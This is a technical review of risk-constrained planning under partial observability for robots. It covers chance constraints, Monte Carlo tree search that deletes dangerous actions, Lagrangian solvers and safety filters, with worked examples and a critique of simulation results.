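Optimistic risk estimates suit a search that finishes, because they never rule out an acceptable action. But if the robot runs out of time and the search stops early, the risk calculated for the chosen policy may still depend partly on these estimates and be too low. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives a small example with a risk limit of 2/3. RAO\* stops before exploring one state, to which the simple heuristic assigns zero risk. Yet any deterministic policy that takes a certain action leading towards that state has a total risk of 3/4. The paper concludes that a planner that may have to stop at any moment needs an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, and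 RAO\* has only a lower bound.

RAO\* returns deterministic policies, which always take the same action at the same belief, and under a chance constraint these are not always the best. At $\Delta = 0.05$, the yard robot's best deterministic choice is the long path, with an expected reward of 15. If it took the short path with probability 3/8 and the long path otherwise, its execution risk would be exactly 0.05 and its expected reward 18.75. RAMCP, the planner in *Expectation Optimization*, can find such mixtures. It simulates many futures, builds a tree from them and solves a linear program for the probability of each action. A designer may not want a robot to randomize in this way, because on the runs where it takes the short path, its risk is twice the stated limit.

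### One limit at the start, or a limit at every belief

The constraint as defined so far applies only to the initial belief. The bounds that RAO\* passes down are derived from this constraint, so they don't restrict the plan any further. A plan can therefore satisfy the constraint and still be very risky on an unlikely branch.

Suppose the yard also has a jump that is worth 200 but ends in the strip with probability 0.9, and that the robot may cross once, now or after waiting for one step. At $\Delta = 0.15$, jumping immediately is out of the question. But consider this plan: wait, then jump if the sensor reports a bump, and otherwise take the long path. The robot is on safe ground while it waits, so a bump is a false alarm, with probability 0.1. The execution risk is

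$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.108,$$

and the expected reward is $0.1 \times 200 + 0.9 \times 15 = 33.5$, against 25 for the short path. This is the best deterministic plan that the constraint allows. It uses a meaningless noise in the sensor as a coin toss to decide whether to do something nearly suicidal.

If the false alarm occurs and the robot plans again with the same $\Delta$, it won't jump, because the risk is now 0.9. The planner therefore chose to wait because of a reward that the robot will never try to collect. Ordinary POMDP planning doesn't have this problem, because any later part of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the belief where it begins. This no longer holds with a chance constraint at the root.

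One remedy is to give the new planning session the bound that the old plan passed down, which would be about 1.3 and so no limit at all. The robot would then be consistent and jump. The other remedy is to impose a limit at every belief where the robot still has to act:

$$\text{er}(b, \pi) \le \Delta \quad \text{for every such belief } b.$$

Zhitnikov and Indelman attribute this repeated limit to RAO\* and use it in their chance-constrained planners. They contrast it with a 2011 motion planner by Bry and Roy, which applies the limit only at the root. The repeated limit rules out the plan with the jump because its risk after the false alarm is 0.9.

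The repeated limit also forbids the short path at $\Delta = 0.15$ when the robot looks two steps ahead, because the risk after a bump is already 0.47 whatever the robot does next. The long path is still allowed, since its risk after a bump is 0.14 if the robot then stays put. A belief threshold of 0.85 would give the same results with a one-step look-ahead. However, the repeated limit doesn't test the last beliefs in the tree individually, and covers them only through the average risk of the beliefs before them. With a one-step look-ahead, the repeated limit applies only at the root, so the robot can take the short path again.

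The repeated limit constrains the robot's plans, but it may not match how the robot later treats its real belief. At the start of each planning session, Zhitnikov and Indelman's chance-constrained planners discard the particles in the failure set, as does their remedy for an empty safe action set. So a planner may reject the short path because a bump would leave the risk at 0.47, but if the robot did feel that bump, the next session would begin by setting the risk to zero. As before, this reset is sound only if entering the strip would have stopped the robot.

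Applying the limit in each session does not cap the risk over the robot's working life either, because each new session allows the full $\Delta$ again, as with the tolerance $\epsilon$.

### What the limit should be at each depth

The limit need not be the same at every belief. In the general form of the constraint, each depth $\ell$ of the tree has its own limit $\Delta_\ell$. Zhitnikov and Indelman wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, nobody had settled how to choose these limits. They began by setting them all equal.

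The same limit $\Delta$ on execution risk is stricter for longer plans. If every step has a 0.02 chance of failure, the probability of surviving $L$ steps is $0.98^L$, so a plan can contain eight such steps at $\Delta = 0.15$ but not nine. Zhitnikov and Indelman call this undesirable because a policy that is acceptable over a short look-ahead can become unacceptable over a longer one, and because the limit doesn't specify what standard each individual belief has to meet.

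The robot that takes nine steps really is more likely to end up in the strip than the one that takes eight, so the constraint works as intended if the designer meant $\Delta$ as a limit for the whole mission. The problem arises when the look-ahead is shorter than the mission. A planner that looks ten steps ahead in a thousand-step mission applies $\Delta$ to an arbitrary stretch of it, whose length usually depends on the available computing time. Pariente and Indelman face a similar choice with their CVaR planner and list the trade-off between risk per step and risk over a whole run among its limitations.

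Dividing the mission's limit equally among its steps keeps the total failure probability within the limit, but it can rule out plans that are safe enough. With a limit of 0.15 and ten steps, each step may have a failure probability of at most 0.015. This forbids a plan with one crossing at 0.02 and nine steps that carry no risk, even though the plan's total of 0.02 is far below the limit.

Zhitnikov and Indelman instead propose loosening the limit for beliefs with more steps ahead of them. If $\delta = 1 - \Delta$ is the required probability of survival, a belief with $d$ steps to go needs a survival probability of only $\delta^{d+1}$. This keeps the standard per step roughly constant but can allow a very high total risk. With $\delta = 0.7$ and two steps to go, the root needs only $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$, so the planner may accept an execution risk of 66%.

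In their simulations, the robot collided more often with the scaled limit than with the equal one. They ran two chance-constrained planners 50 times each at $\delta = 0.7$ with a two-step look-ahead. When the robot had to reach a fixed goal, it collided in 13 and 11 runs with the equal limit and in 24 and 20 runs with the scaled one. When it had to follow a moving target, those counts rose from 23 and 22 to 32 and 36. Each run contained 21 planning sessions, so the counts do not estimate the risk that $\Delta$ was meant to cap.

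## Keeping dangerous actions out of the search

Whether the limit applies to beliefs or to execution risk, the planner has to enforce it during the search. The search evaluates actions by simulating them, and the results enter the averages that the planner uses to choose an action. A dangerous action can therefore affect the robot's choice even if the robot will never take it. Zhitnikov and Indelman designed their 2025 algorithm to prevent this. As soon as a simulation shows that an action is dangerous, the algorithm deletes the action from the tree, then removes its contribution from every average above it.

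### Monte Carlo tree search on beliefs

Monte Carlo tree search builds the belief tree out of many simulated runs. Each run starts at the root and works its way down, choosing an action and simulating an observation at every step. At the belief with history $h$, it takes the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(h, a) = \hat{Q}(ha) + \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\ln n(h)}{n(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat{Q}(ha)$ is the average return of the runs that took action $a$ at this belief, $n(h)$ is the number of runs that passed through the belief, and $n(ha)$ is the number that took $a$. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant $\kappa$ scales it.

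Suppose the yard robot's search has tried waiting ten times, for an average of 0, and the long path in all its other runs, for an average of 15. With $\kappa = 20$, it will not try waiting again until the long path has had about 1,000 runs. Because the logarithm keeps growing, the search eventually tries every action again, since a poor average might just be bad luck.

Continuous actions and sensor readings need an extra rule. Without one, the search could draw a new reading on every run, never return to an old belief, and learn almost nothing about later steps. *Double progressive widening* limits how quickly new actions and readings are added. The search may add an action at a belief only while the number already there is at most $k_a\, n(h)^{\alpha_a}$, and a similar rule limits the readings under each action. Otherwise, the search reuses the actions and readings it already has. With $k_a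 = 1$ and $\alpha_a = 1/2$, a belief has about ten actions after 100 runs through it.

When a run ends, the search goes back up the tree and adds the run's return to the average of every action the run took. The estimated value of a belief is then

$$\hat{V}(h) = \sum_a \frac{n(ha)}{n(h)}\, \hat{Q}(ha).$$

### How a dangerous action distorts the average

This formula gives the value of a belief for a robot that picks actions in the same proportions as the search, including those the search tries only to find out how bad they are. Suppose a future belief offers a safe action worth 10 and a dangerous one worth −100, and the safe one has had 80% of the runs. The estimated value is

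$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-100) = -12.$$

The robot would never take the dangerous action, so the belief is really worth 10. If the alternative at the root is waiting, which is worth 0, the planner will wait when it should go ahead.

This error shrinks as the search continues. Once the dangerous action's share of the runs falls below one in eleven, the estimate is positive, and at 1% it is 8.9. But a robot that has to act within a second may not have time to search that long.

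A dangerous action can also make the search overestimate the value of a belief. In the yard, the short path is worth 25 and the long path 15. If the search has given the short path 50% of its runs, the long path 30% and waiting 20%, the estimated value is 17, which is more than the robot can get without the short path. Further searching increases this error because the short path has the highest reward and gets more and more of the runs, so the estimate moves towards 25.

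Passing the value of the best action up the search tree, instead of the average, would not be enough. Zhitnikov and Indelman point out that the best-looking action changes during the search, and the values of actions that looked best earlier remain in the averages higher in the tree. When the dangerous action has the highest value, as in the yard example, taking the maximum would select the wrong value.

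### Test, delete and correct

The 2025 algorithm adds a safety test to the ordinary search. At each belief, a run goes through these steps:

1. Choose an action. This is the one with the highest score, after adding a new action to the list if the widening rule allows it.
2. Compute the propagated belief.
3. If the widening rule allows a new reading, simulate one and compute the posterior belief. Otherwise, go to a posterior that is already in the tree and skip to step 6.
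4. Check that the safety score is at least $\delta$ for both the propagated and the posterior belief.
5. If either fails, delete the action and everything below it, correct the counts and averages up to the root, and return to step 1 at the same belief.
6. Continue from the posterior until the run reaches the end of the horizon, then update the counts and averages on the way back up.

When a test fails, the run continues with another action. It may add only one new action at each belief, so it cannot keep adding and deleting forever.

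The algorithm deletes only the last action before the dangerous belief. Earlier actions on that branch can stay, just as waiting became safe once the planner removed the short path from the next step.

For each new reading, the algorithm reruns the whole belief update instead of reusing the belief it has already propagated. Zhitnikov and Indelman did this to test more beliefs, since a particle filter gives a slightly different result each time. Testing more beliefs catches more dangers, but this kind of repeated sampling can also reject the long path by mistake.

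Deletion removes only the exact action that failed. If actions are continuous, the search may later sample a nearly identical one, which stays in the tree until one of its own simulated readings leads to a dangerous belief.

Deleting dangerous actions from the search tree matters in any search that can change how it classifies an action. ConstrainedZero, the planner by Moss and colleagues, refines its estimate of failure probability as it searches, so it may accept an action and later reject it. In their 2024 preprint, Zhitnikov and Indelman wrote that dangerous actions take no part in ConstrainedZero's planning. The 2025 version corrects this to say that such actions may take part, because ConstrainedZero does not clean the tree after reclassifying an action.

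### A correction with numbers

Suppose the search has made 20 runs, with no discounting. Eight waited at the root, for an average return of 0. The other 12 moved, for an immediate reward of −1. Ten of these reached the belief in the earlier example, where eight took the safe action and two took the dangerous one. The first simulated readings after the dangerous action had led to safe beliefs. The remaining two runs reached another belief, with a value of 0.

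The next run takes the dangerous action again, and this time the simulated reading leads to a belief that fails the test. For each belief the planner stores the total $n(h)\hat{V}(h)$, so it can correct the averages by subtraction. At the belief where the dangerous action started, the total was $10 \times (-12) = -120$. Without the two deleted runs, it is

$$-120 - 2 \times (-100) = 80,$$

and dividing by the eight remaining runs gives a value of 10.

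One level up, the total for moving was $12 \times (-11) = -132$. The planner takes out what the corrected belief used to contribute and puts in what it contributes now:

$$-132 - 10 \times (-1 - 12) + 8 \times (-1 + 10) = 70.$$

Ten runs now support this total, so the average is 7.

| Quantity | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Runs through the future belief | 10 | 8 |
| Estimated value of the future belief | −12 | 10 |
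| Runs that moved at the root | 12 | 10 |
| Average return for moving | −11 | 7 |
| All runs at the root | 20 | 18 |

The planner finally chooses the root action with the highest average, without the exploration bonus. Before the correction it would have waited, but now it moves. In a deeper tree, the planner repeats the second calculation at every level up to the root.

These sums assume a search without *rollouts*. A rollout is a quick simulated continuation from a new belief, which gives the belief a first estimate before the search has tried any actions there. The parent action then counts one more run through the belief than the belief itself does. For that case, the paper's formula multiplies the step reward $\rho$, the belief's value and the rollout's return all by $n(h) + 1$. This appears to be a slip, because the rollout happened only once. The belief's contribution should be

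$$(n(h) + 1)\,\rho + n(h)\,\hat{V}(h) + \text{rollout return}.$$

Used literally, the printed formula would leave errors in the averages after a deletion.

The claim that only safe actions influence the search also does not fully hold for rollouts. They check safety only one step ahead and continue even if no action passes the check. The beliefs they reach are not in the tree and never trigger a deletion, so rewards collected after a dangerous belief can remain in the averages.

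### Why the planner has to keep deleting

A planner never finishes deleting dangerous actions when the actions are continuous, whereas with only six possible actions it might delete the dangerous ones early. Zhitnikov and Indelman show this with the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, which states that if events are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, then with probability one infinitely many of them occur.

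Suppose that at some belief the planner draws new actions independently, and that each has the same probability $p > 0$ of being dangerous. Let $E_i$ be the event that the $i$-th action is dangerous. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} P(E_i) = p + p + p + \cdots = \infty,$$

so a search that continues forever will draw infinitely many dangerous actions at this belief, even if only one action in a million is dangerous. The 2024 preprint by Zhitnikov and Indelman also gives a simpler calculation. The probability of drawing no dangerous action in $k$ attempts is $(1-p)^k$, which goes to zero. With $p = 0.05$, it is about 0.6% after 100 attempts.

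They conclude that deletion is necessary because these actions can shift the averages even in the limit. The lemma alone doesn't prove that, because it shows how many dangerous actions there will be, while the averages depend on the share of runs these actions receive. With the widening rule above, a belief has 100 actions after 10,000 runs. If 20 are dangerous and the search tries each of those once, they take up 0.2% of the runs. At a value of −100 each, they lower the average by only about 0.2.

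The convergence result that Zhitnikov and Indelman use for search without constraints implies that actions with poor returns lose their influence in the limit, however many there are. Dangerous actions with high returns remain a problem, because an unconstrained search converges to the value of a robot that takes the short path, and more computing does not change this. Deleting dangerous actions is therefore essential when their returns are high, and otherwise speeds up the search.

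### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

The proof covers a modified algorithm that has no rollouts and uses a power of the visit count, instead of a logarithm, in its exploration bonus. The widening exponents depend on the depth in the tree. When the search returns to an old reading, it picks the least-visited one instead of a random one. These changes make sure every branch gets enough runs.

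**Theorem.** Under the assumptions below, the estimated value of every belief and action in the tree converges in probability to the best value achievable under the constraint $P(c = 1) = 1$. The values converge at an exponential rate in the number of simulated runs.

"Exponential" has a technical meaning here. A property is *exponentially sure* in $n$ if it holds with probability at least

$$1 - C e^{-k n^{\eta}}$$

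for some positive constants $C$, $k$ and $\eta$. If $\eta$ is small, this can still be slow. With $C = k = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, for example, the bound on the probability of failure is 14% after a thousand runs and 2% after a million.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The reward lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. This excludes some common measures of uncertainty, such as differential entropy, which has no lower limit.
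- The planner's random choice of new actions covers the action space well enough. For every $\Delta > 0$, it must have a probability of at least $\min(1, \theta \Delta^p)$ of drawing an action whose value is within $\Delta$ of the best, for some $\theta > 0$ and $p > 1$.
- The particle filter is deterministic, so the same belief, action and reading always lead to the same next belief. The proof also treats the particles as the true belief.
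- If the planner's estimate of the constraint converges, it converges to the right value.

Zhitnikov and Indelman argue that the first two assumptions are needed only to prove the rate and don't affect practical use. But the second can matter for safety, because under the constraint the best action has to be safe. If the only safe action is to stand exactly still, a continuous sampler has no chance of drawing it, and the designer has to add it by hand.

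The assumption about the constraint is more serious because it is part of what a safety guarantee would have to prove. They leave its proof to future research, and the exponential rate applies only to the values, not the constraint.

The proof reduces the problem to a 2013 result by Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud for search without constraints. The paper argues briefly that deletion removes only dangerous actions and repairs the counts, so the older proof still applies. But by the Borel–Cantelli argument, the deletions never stop, and a fuller proof would need to show that endless corrections don't disturb the convergence of what remains. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the version with rollouts and random revisits used in most of the paper's comparisons.

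### Lagrangian solvers

An older approach keeps dangerous actions in the tree and charges for them. The designer sets a limit $g$ on the expected total cost $G^{\pi}(b_0)$, and the solver looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; V^{\pi}(b_0) - \lambda \left( G^{\pi}(b_0) - g \right).$$

The solver automatically adjusts the penalty $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier. It searches for a good policy at the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. Lee and colleagues brought this method to tree search for POMDPs in 2018, and Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer extended it to continuous spaces in 2023.

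Like any constraint, a cost limit spares the designer from guessing a penalty. It can also cap a quantity that adds up over time, such as fuel, which a separate test on each belief cannot do. Zhitnikov and Indelman themselves find the underlying mathematics appealing because it turns the problem into a linear program, where every local optimum is also global. This formulation also allows policies that choose between paths at random. If the yard robot is allowed a 0.05 probability of ending up in the strip, the multiplier settles at 125, where the short and long paths are equally good. Mixing them in the right proportion gives a reward of 18.75, which no deterministic policy can reach.

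Their main objection is that the limit holds only once the solver has converged, and a robot has to act before then. Suppose the limit is zero, so the yard robot should wait. Waiting becomes the best choice only when $\lambda$ exceeds 750. If the solver starts $\lambda$ at zero and raises it by 100 times the estimated violation at each update, it needs about 325 updates to pass 750, even with perfect estimates. If it stops before then, it sends the robot across the yard.

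A large multiplier also makes the estimates noisy. At $\lambda = 750$, if each run records only whether the robot ended in the strip, the penalty for the long path has a standard deviation of about 105, so the planner needs around 440 runs to bring the standard error down to 5. To save time, these solvers also update $\lambda$ after a single run through the tree instead of waiting for the search to converge.

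The same averages that turned 10 into −12 cause another problem. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, a dangerous action that has a cost of one unit and is tried in 20% of the runs at a belief lowers the belief's value by 200, even though the robot would not choose that action. Beliefs where every action is harmless therefore look much better than they should. Zhitnikov and Indelman argue that this drives the robot as far as possible from the danger, even when the goal is near the danger, and report this behaviour in simulation.

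These objections are strongest when the limit is zero, the limit they chose for their comparison. If the cost is one for every dangerous belief and the limit is zero, the expected-cost constraint is identical to their constraint at $\epsilon = 0$, so both planners solve the same problem. A designer who accepts a positive limit would often need a much smaller multiplier, which would also reduce the distortion. In the yard, for example, a multiplier of 125 is enough for a limit of 0.05.

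Jamgochian and colleagues also developed a hierarchical version, which plans over ready-made behaviours instead of single actions and gives some assurance before convergence. The designer must write those behaviours and make sure that each is feasible where the robot would use it.

### A cost limit at every belief

Lagrangian solvers apply their limit on expected cost only at the root, so they can choose a plan that the robot would abandon when it replanned, such as waiting for a false alarm and then jumping. Ho and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with *recursively constrained* POMDPs, which apply the limit again at each future belief.

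According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, this solves the inconsistency, and whenever the planner stops, it satisfies its constraint with respect to the tree built so far. This addresses two of their objections to Lagrangian solvers. The robot may still accept a small expected cost at each belief, so the planner keeps the flexibility of a cost budget.

They also object that the method needs upper and lower bounds on the value of unexplored beliefs to guide its search. These bounds are easy to find if the reward for each state has a known range, but are often unavailable if the reward depends on the whole belief. Their other objection is that the exploration method works only with discrete spaces. Neither objection applies to a robot with a short list of actions and readings and an ordinary reward.

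### Safety control outside the search

*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* handles safety outside the search tree, so safety and planning can use different time steps. In one of its tests, a robot on a line gets its best measurements right beside the unsafe area. Shortening the time step of the Lagrangian planner CPFT-DPW from 1 to 0.1 raised the share of safe runs from 35% to 79% but lowered the share that reached the goal from 90% to 66%. (One sentence in the paper reverses this effect, but its figures and explanation agree with the results given here.) With shorter steps, the planner could react more often but could not look as far ahead. The paper acknowledges that such planners limit expected cost, a different problem from the one it addresses, so the test is better evidence about time steps than about which method is safer.

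The proposed design has separate controllers. The first steers towards the goal as if the robot were at the average position of its particles. The second changes that command where necessary to reduce uncertainty, for example by sending the robot to touch a wall. A *safety filter* then makes the smallest change needed to keep the command safe. On a floating robot with 8,000 particles, the second controller ran 10 times a second and the filter ran 50 times a second.

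The filter gives each particle a margin, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, and records the smallest margin since the last measurement. It ranks the $N$ particles by this number and protects the safest

$$r = \lceil (N + 1)(1 - \beta) \rceil,$$

where $\beta$ is the permitted probability of failure between two measurements. With 8,000 particles and $\beta = 0.1$, it protects 7,201 and may disregard the other 799. For each protected particle, a condition called a *control barrier function* restricts the command so that the particle cannot cross into the failure set. The filter then finds the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

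The guarantee comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the true state is like one more particle drawn from the same belief, then with probability at least $1 - \beta$ it does no worse than the worst protected particle. Unlike a test at each step of a tree, the guarantee covers the whole interval between measurements.

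Over $M$ intervals, the guaranteed probability of safety is $(1 - \beta)^M$. With five measurements a second for ten seconds and $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 61%. It falls to 0.5% at $\beta = 0.1$, which the paper used in one environment because the robot would not otherwise have moved. The robot did far better in practice than this lower bound, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

A designer can instead start from the permitted failure probability for the whole mission, $\delta_a$, and work out $\beta$. The paper's formula for this is $\beta = 1 - \delta_a^{1/M}$, which appears to be a slip for

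$$\beta = 1 - (1 - \delta_a)^{1/M}.$$

With $\delta_a = 0.05$ and 50 intervals, the correct value is about 0.001, which requires at least 975 particles. The printed formula gives 0.058, which would guarantee safety with a probability of 5% instead of 95%.

The guarantee also assumes that a permitted command always exists and that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is true only in the limit of very many particles. It further assumes that a measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. The paper reports no such case in its simulations and experiments, but one occurs on the short path in the yard, where a bump lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.53. The filter's guarantee therefore excludes the event that Zhitnikov and Indelman test for when they check posterior beliefs.

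Separation also lets the controllers work against each other. In one simulated run, the robot bumped into a wall and its belief split into two groups of particles, one of them partly inside the goal. The goal controller kept steering in a direction that would have taken the other group through the unsafe area, so the filter kept blocking it and the robot stood still until time ran out. The remedy is to monitor progress and switch to the most promising direction after one second without new information. This got the robot moving again, though the paper doesn't claim it always will.

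A tree search that removes dangerous actions avoids this particular deadlock, because it values each belief using only the actions the robot will still be allowed to take there. A designer could run a safety filter underneath such a search, which would plan in long time steps while the filter checked commands between them. But whenever the filter changed a command, the robot would depart from the plan the search had evaluated, so the planner's values would be correct only if its model included the filter.

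## What the simulations found

Removing dangerous actions from the search should make a robot safer and give the planner more accurate values for choosing actions. Zhitnikov and Indelman claim both benefits for their 2025 algorithm, writing that even with very little search it picks a much safer action than the baseline does, and that it "constantly yields better" reward. They tested these claims on simulated problems and measured search effort in *tree queries*, each of which is one simulated run through the belief tree.

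In the first two problems the baseline was CPFT-DPW, the Lagrangian planner of Jamgochian and colleagues. Zhitnikov and Indelman set its cost to one for every dangerous belief and its cost limit to zero, so both planners faced the same constraint. Both used $\delta = 1$ and 500 particles. Each planner controlled the robot in 70 trials, and in each trial the robot repeatedly planned, acted, took a reading and updated its belief.

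The detailed figures in this section date from 2024. The 2025 article gives the same collision counts for the second problem but changes some settings elsewhere.

| Problem | Planner | Tree queries | Trials with a collision | Average reward ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | CPFT-DPW | 1,000 | 0 of 70 | −46,500 ± 136 |
| Robot vacuum | With deletion | 1,000 | 0 of 70 | −28,086 ± 14,399 |
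| Cliff and pit | CPFT-DPW | 15 | 16 of 70 | −75.7 ± 57.7 |
| Cliff and pit | With deletion | 15 | 0 of 70 | −115.3 ± 94.3 |

### The robot vacuum

A robot vacuum cleaner knows the layout of a room but not its own position in it. The state consists of the robot's position, its heading and whether it has reached the goal or the stairs. The robot has six actions: stay, turn 45 degrees left or right on the spot, or drive forward 2.5 units, either straight or while turning left or right. Its lidar uses a laser to measure the distance to the wall straight ahead, with an error of about 1%.

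Reaching the goal adds 10,000 to the reward, hitting the stairs subtracts 10,000, and each step subtracts 1,000. A trial lasts at most 50 steps. Zhitnikov and Indelman also added a rectangular area that the robot must avoid. The safety constraint covers this rectangle but not the stairs, which only reduce the reward.

Neither planner drove the robot into the unsafe area, so the results on this problem don't show which is safer. With no collisions in 70 trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 4%. The planner with deletion earned a reward about 18,400 higher than the baseline's, a difference more than ten times its standard error. The baseline never reached the goal. Its root-mean-square final distance from the goal was about 29 units, compared with 7.5 for the planner with deletion.

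According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, the baseline drove as far from the unsafe area as it could because penalties for dangerous actions had lowered the value of every belief near that area. The result fits this explanation, but an unsuitable multiplier could also have driven the robot away, and the two planners used different rollouts. Running the new planner with deletion switched off and everything else unchanged would have been a better test.

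### A cliff and a pit

In the second problem, a version of the *light–dark* problem, the robot moves along a line. It starts somewhere between 6 and 8 and should stop within 0.75 of zero. There is a cliff at −0.75 and a pit between 1 and 3. The pit covers exactly the stretch where the sensor is accurate, so the robot cannot safely go there to find out where it is. (The printed definition of the safe space takes the intersection of the two safe stretches, which is empty. It should evidently be their union.)

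The robot has 13 actions. It can stay put, or move left or right by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 6. Staying put gives a reward of 100 inside the goal and a penalty of 100 outside it. Any other action gives a penalty equal to the robot's distance from zero, and the reward also falls as the variance of the belief grows. Each trial consists of five actions.

With only 15 tree queries per decision, little more than one for each action, the baseline caused a collision in 16 of 70 trials and the planner with deletion caused none. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so this is good evidence for the first claim. So little search could be enough because, if the robot jumps 6 to the left from its starting belief, about half of its particles land in the pit. The propagated belief fails the test, and the planner deletes the jump the first time it tries it. A Lagrangian planner has to raise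 its multiplier far enough to outweigh the reward, and 15 queries give it little time.

But the experiment covers only one setting, $\delta = 1$, where the rule reduces to the support-based test applied to particles, so the result doesn't show how well the planner works with a lower threshold. There are also no results for larger numbers of queries, which would show how much search the baseline needs to become safe.

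The second claim, that deletion improves reward, does not hold here. The planner with deletion earned about 40 points less than the baseline on average, a difference of three standard errors. This is not surprising, since it avoided a risky jump that sometimes earned reward. The reward function also doesn't penalize falls, and every trial counts five steps whether or not the robot has fallen. With a penalty of more than about 173 points per fall, the planner with deletion would have earned more than the baseline on the same trials. Deletion can therefore improve reward, as it did for the vacuum, but it doesn't always do so.

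### Tiny obstacles and a second belief

The simulations also compare two versions of the new planner on two further problems. One tests the robot's ordinary belief. The other also maintains a *safety-conditioned belief* and tests that instead. Before simulating each action, it discards the particles in this belief that are inside obstacles.

In the first of these problems, the robot has to find its own position and a landmark's at the same time, a task called simultaneous localization and mapping. It can move in eight directions or stay put. The reward falls as the robot's distance from the goal and its uncertainty increase. Zhitnikov and Indelman scattered tiny obstacles at random over 80% of the cells in a rectangle and ran 50 trials of at most 20 planning sessions each. In this problem, the version with the ordinary belief rejected every action, including staying put.

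At $\delta = 0.8$, the version with the safety-conditioned belief kept going, but it collided in 18 of 50 trials (36%), with an average reward of −106.4 ± 12.4. This collision rate doesn't necessarily mean the constraint failed, because the constraint limits the risk at each step, not over a whole trial. The threshold allows a 20% chance of being inside an obstacle at each step, so a robot that takes just two steps at that limit avoids a collision with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$, which happens to match the observed rate of collision-free trials.

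A second set-up, which the journal article omits, filled the whole rectangle with obstacles. Both versions collided in 28 of 70 trials, and their average rewards were −109.9 ± 11.6 with the safety-conditioned belief and −106.7 ± 12.8 without it. Conditioning on survival had no visible effect on collisions in this set-up, although it kept the planner from running out of actions in the first.

### Pushing a puck

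The experiments on the last problem, PushBox2D, are the most informative because they vary the threshold and switch parts of the algorithm on and off. A disk-shaped robot must knock a puck into a goal area while keeping itself and the puck away from forbidden regions. The state consists of the robot's and puck's positions in the plane. One action ends the trial, and each of the others moves the robot by one unit. A noisy sensor measures the puck's position relative to the robot, and an exact one detects contact between them. Each setting had 20 trials of at most 20 planning sessions, with 1,500 tree queries per session and 500 particles.

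The table gives the results for the version with the ordinary belief. "Both" means the planner tested the propagated belief and the posteriors.

| $\delta$ | Beliefs tested | Rollouts | Trials without a collision | Trials in which the puck reached the goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | −20.7 ± 4.3 |
| 0.3 | both | yes | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 | −32.3 ± 11.6 |
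| 0.7 | both | yes | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | −41.6 ± 9.3 |
| 0.7 | posteriors only | yes | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 | −34.1 ± 9.2 |
| 0.7 | both | no | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | −59.9 ± 0.3 |
| 1 | both | yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | −60.2 ± 0.2 |
| 1 | posteriors only | yes | 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 | −35.8 ± 7.6 |

When the planner tests both beliefs, a higher threshold makes the robot safer but lowers its reward. At $\delta = 0$ every belief passes, and the robot collided in every trial. At $\delta = 1$ it never collided, but it also never got the puck to the goal. A designer could use results like these to choose a threshold, though with 20 trials per setting, each collision rate is uncertain by around 20 percentage points either way.

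Zhitnikov and Indelman conclude that testing the propagated belief "significantly improves safety while preserving reaching the goal by the puck". That is fair for the ordinary belief at $\delta = 0.7$, where the number of safe trials rose from 6 to 14 and the puck reached the goal in 16 trials instead of 18. With the safety-conditioned belief, safe trials rose from 4 to 13, but the puck reached the goal in 13 trials instead of 18. At $\delta = 1$, the test made every trial safe, but the robot stopped achieving anything.

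The two rows at $\delta = 1$ also show that actions can be safe "with respect to the tree" and still often lead to collisions. By the theorem on propagated beliefs, a planner that could simulate every possible reading would classify actions the same way with or without the extra test. Without that test, the planner in the simulations still deleted every action for which it had found a dangerous posterior, but the robot collided in 16 of 20 trials, presumably because the planner had not simulated the readings that would have revealed the danger.

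Rollouts were also essential. Without them, the puck never reached the goal at $\delta = 0.7$, and the average reward was almost the same as for the overcautious robot at $\delta = 1$. The robot still collided in 7 of 20 trials. The convergence theorem covers a version of the algorithm without rollouts, though not exactly the one used in the experiment. The result still suggests that 1,500 queries are far too few for guaranteed convergence in the limit to help in practice.

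The safety-conditioned belief again had no consistent effect on collisions. With both beliefs tested and rollouts on, the safety-conditioned version had 9 safe trials at $\delta = 0.3$ and 13 at $\delta = 0.7$, compared with 6 and 14 for the ordinary belief. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Zhitnikov and Indelman report that maintaining the second belief at most doubled the running time. The extra time is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding an empty action set, at least when a collision would have stopped the robot.

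For the journal version, Zhitnikov and Indelman made the puck's movement less random and compared their planner with an ordinary tree search that adds a safety bonus to the reward. They report that this search kept the robot as far as possible from the obstacle, and they attribute this to the dangerous actions left in its averages. The printed reward formula could also explain the result if the search actually used it, because it subtracts 1,000 whenever the robot touches the puck, which the robot must do to complete the task. But that term is probably a mistake, since the rewards between −20 and −60 in the 2024 trials would have been impossible with such a penalty.

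### Planning time in the 2022 experiments

The 2022 experiments tested whether a constraint on beliefs is faster to enforce than a chance constraint. Zhitnikov and Indelman had a robot navigate to a fixed goal in one problem and track a moving target in another. As a baseline, they built their own continuous version of a chance-constrained planner. They report "unprecedented celerity compared to the baseline", with the same performance on collisions.

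The constraint on beliefs is plausibly faster, since with no tolerance it needs neither the second check nor the second belief that a chance constraint requires. Later work found that the second belief at most doubled the running time. If the same holds for these problems, the second belief is unlikely to explain a very large difference in speed, and most of any larger gain would have to come from rejecting actions early and skipping the second check. How much time this saves depends on the problem, since a planner that finds few dangerous beliefs can rarely stop early.

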